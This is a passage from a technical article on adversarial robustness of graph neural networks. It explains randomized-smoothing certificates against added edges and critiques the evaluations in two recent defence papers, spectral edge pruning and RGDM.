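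### What certificates add

No matter how many attacks a tester runs, a stronger one may exist. A certificate removes that doubt for the predictions it covers. The certificates described earlier use a majority vote over randomly altered graphs, and a simplified version shows how such a vote can provide a proof.

Suppose the defender deletes each edge of the given graph with probability $q$, runs the model on what is left, repeats this many times and outputs the most common class. On the clean graph, a share $p$ of the votes goes to the correct class. An attacker now adds $r$ edges. With probability $q^r$, the random deletion removes all of them. In those runs the model receives exactly the kind of graph it would have received without the attack, so the correct class still gets a share $p$ of their votes. Even if it lost every other run, its total share would be at least $q^r p$. The prediction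 is therefore safe if

$$q^r\,p > \tfrac12.$$

With $q=0.6$, this certifies one added edge if the correct class gets more than 83% of the votes. It can never certify two, because $0.6^2=0.36$ is less than one half. Certifying more edges requires more noise, which leaves less of the graph to use. With $q=0.9$, the method can certify six edges if the correct class gets more than 94% of the votes, but the model has to classify each node with only a tenth of its edges.

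For their certificates, Gosch and colleagues also linked 1% of the unlinked node pairs at random, so the votes are already cast on graphs that contain false edges. With a deletion rate of 60%, an exact calculation can then certify a prediction against three added edges, but only if the correct class gets about 99% of the votes. To establish that share with 99% confidence, the defender needs at least 440 runs that all return the correct class.

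A guarantee against three edge changes is useful for a typical Cora ML node with four neighbours, but it is far below the 253 changes that a 5% global budget allows. The guarantee applies only to the vote, which is slower than the original model and may be less accurate. It covers evasion but not poisoning, because every vote comes from the same trained model. Extending it to poisoning would require training a new model on each altered graph. An attacker can also target the certificates, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues did with EvA.

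Few defences come with certificates. Ngo and colleagues left certificates out of their benchmark because most of the defences had no compatible code for computing them. Certificates are most informative when reported next to an attack on the same vote, because the gap between the two results shows how much a stronger attack could still change.

### Two recent defence papers

Practice in 2025 and 2026 is uneven, and two papers illustrate the range.

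#### Spectral edge pruning

Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, proposes deleting the edges that make a model most sensitive to changes. The method has four steps:

1. Train a GNN and take each node's vector from its last hidden layer.
2. Build a second graph that links nodes with similar vectors.
3. Compare the two graphs through their eigenvectors, and give a high score to edges whose ends are close in the original graph but far apart in the second one.
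4. Delete the edges with the highest scores and train a new GNN on the rest.

The experiments use a GCN on Citeseer with 20% of the edges deleted. The attack takes each correctly classified test node and links it to the most similar node of a different class, as judged by the hidden vectors of a GCN trained on the original graph. At most 678 such edges were available, or 14.9% of the total. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

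| Edges added | 0% | 5% | 10% | 14.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 68.4 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 66.2 |
| Pruned graph | 66.2 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

Wang concludes that pruning substantially reduces the damage from an attack that lowered the undefended model's accuracy by only 2.2 points. Pruning itself lowers accuracy by 2.2 points, whether or not anyone attacks. At the largest attack budget, the pruned model is ahead by 0.1 points, which is one paper in the standard Citeseer test set of 1,000.

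The attack is weak because it picks the neighbour whose vector is closest to the target's, while an added neighbour does damage by pulling the target's average away from its original value. In the earlier worked example, this would be like linking the theory paper to the neural network paper with the score nearest to +1, when the successful attacker chose papers with a score of −3.

The paper calls the attack "model-aware", but it computes the false edges once, on the original model, and reuses them on the pruned one. It adds them after pruning, so the experiment doesn't test whether pruning would have removed them. The reported accuracies are the highest reached on the test nodes over 200 rounds of training, and they come from a single split. Running PGD on the undefended GCN would have revealed the main problem in minutes. Before testing a defence, a tester should check that the attack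 does serious damage to an undefended model.

#### RGDM

*RGDM*, from November 2026, reports a much more careful evaluation. Its strongest version adds generated nodes to the graph and then trains SG-GSR, an existing defence. In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the generator and the classifier, and may also change edges at the generated nodes. A second version of the attack passes gradients through the part of the generator that selects edges, using a smooth substitute for its hard threshold. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the new defence adds to SG-GSR:

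| Test | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Standard Metattack | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Adaptive, on the final graph | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Adaptive, through edge selection | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The gain persists under both adaptive attacks, which is true of few earlier defences. It shrinks on all four graphs when the attacker can also account for the edge selection, so further adaptation might reduce it more. On PubMed, the gain is largest without any attack, which shows a useful improvement in general accuracy rather than in robustness.

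The accuracies are surprisingly high. On Cora, a standard Metattack on a quarter of the edges reduces an ordinary GCN to 47.5%. SG-GSR's combined defence keeps 79.1% under the standard attack and 76.9% under the stronger adaptive one, so knowing the whole defence gained the attacker only about two points. SG-GSR may be that robust, but the result comes from only one greedy attack at one budget. Meta-PGD often did more damage than Metattack in earlier tests, and a gradient-free search or edges borrowed from ProGNN would have been a useful check.

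#### The cost of a proper test

Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that whoever proposes a defence should have to prove it is robust. The usual objection is that this takes too much effort, since every defence needs its own attack and some of the attacks they built took days to develop. Most of that time goes into reading code, replacing components that block gradients and trying different settings. AI coding agents can now help with all of this, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2022.

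Tramèr and colleagues ruled out automating adaptive attacks because no single strategy would have broken every image defence they studied. That conclusion may not apply to an agent that reads a defence's code and revises its plan after each failure, because it does not follow a single strategy. A designer could give such an agent the code, the published graphs and a fixed amount of computing time, and let it keep any change that lowers the accuracy of the complete defence. If the agent found no such change, the designer would still have only an upper bound on robustness.
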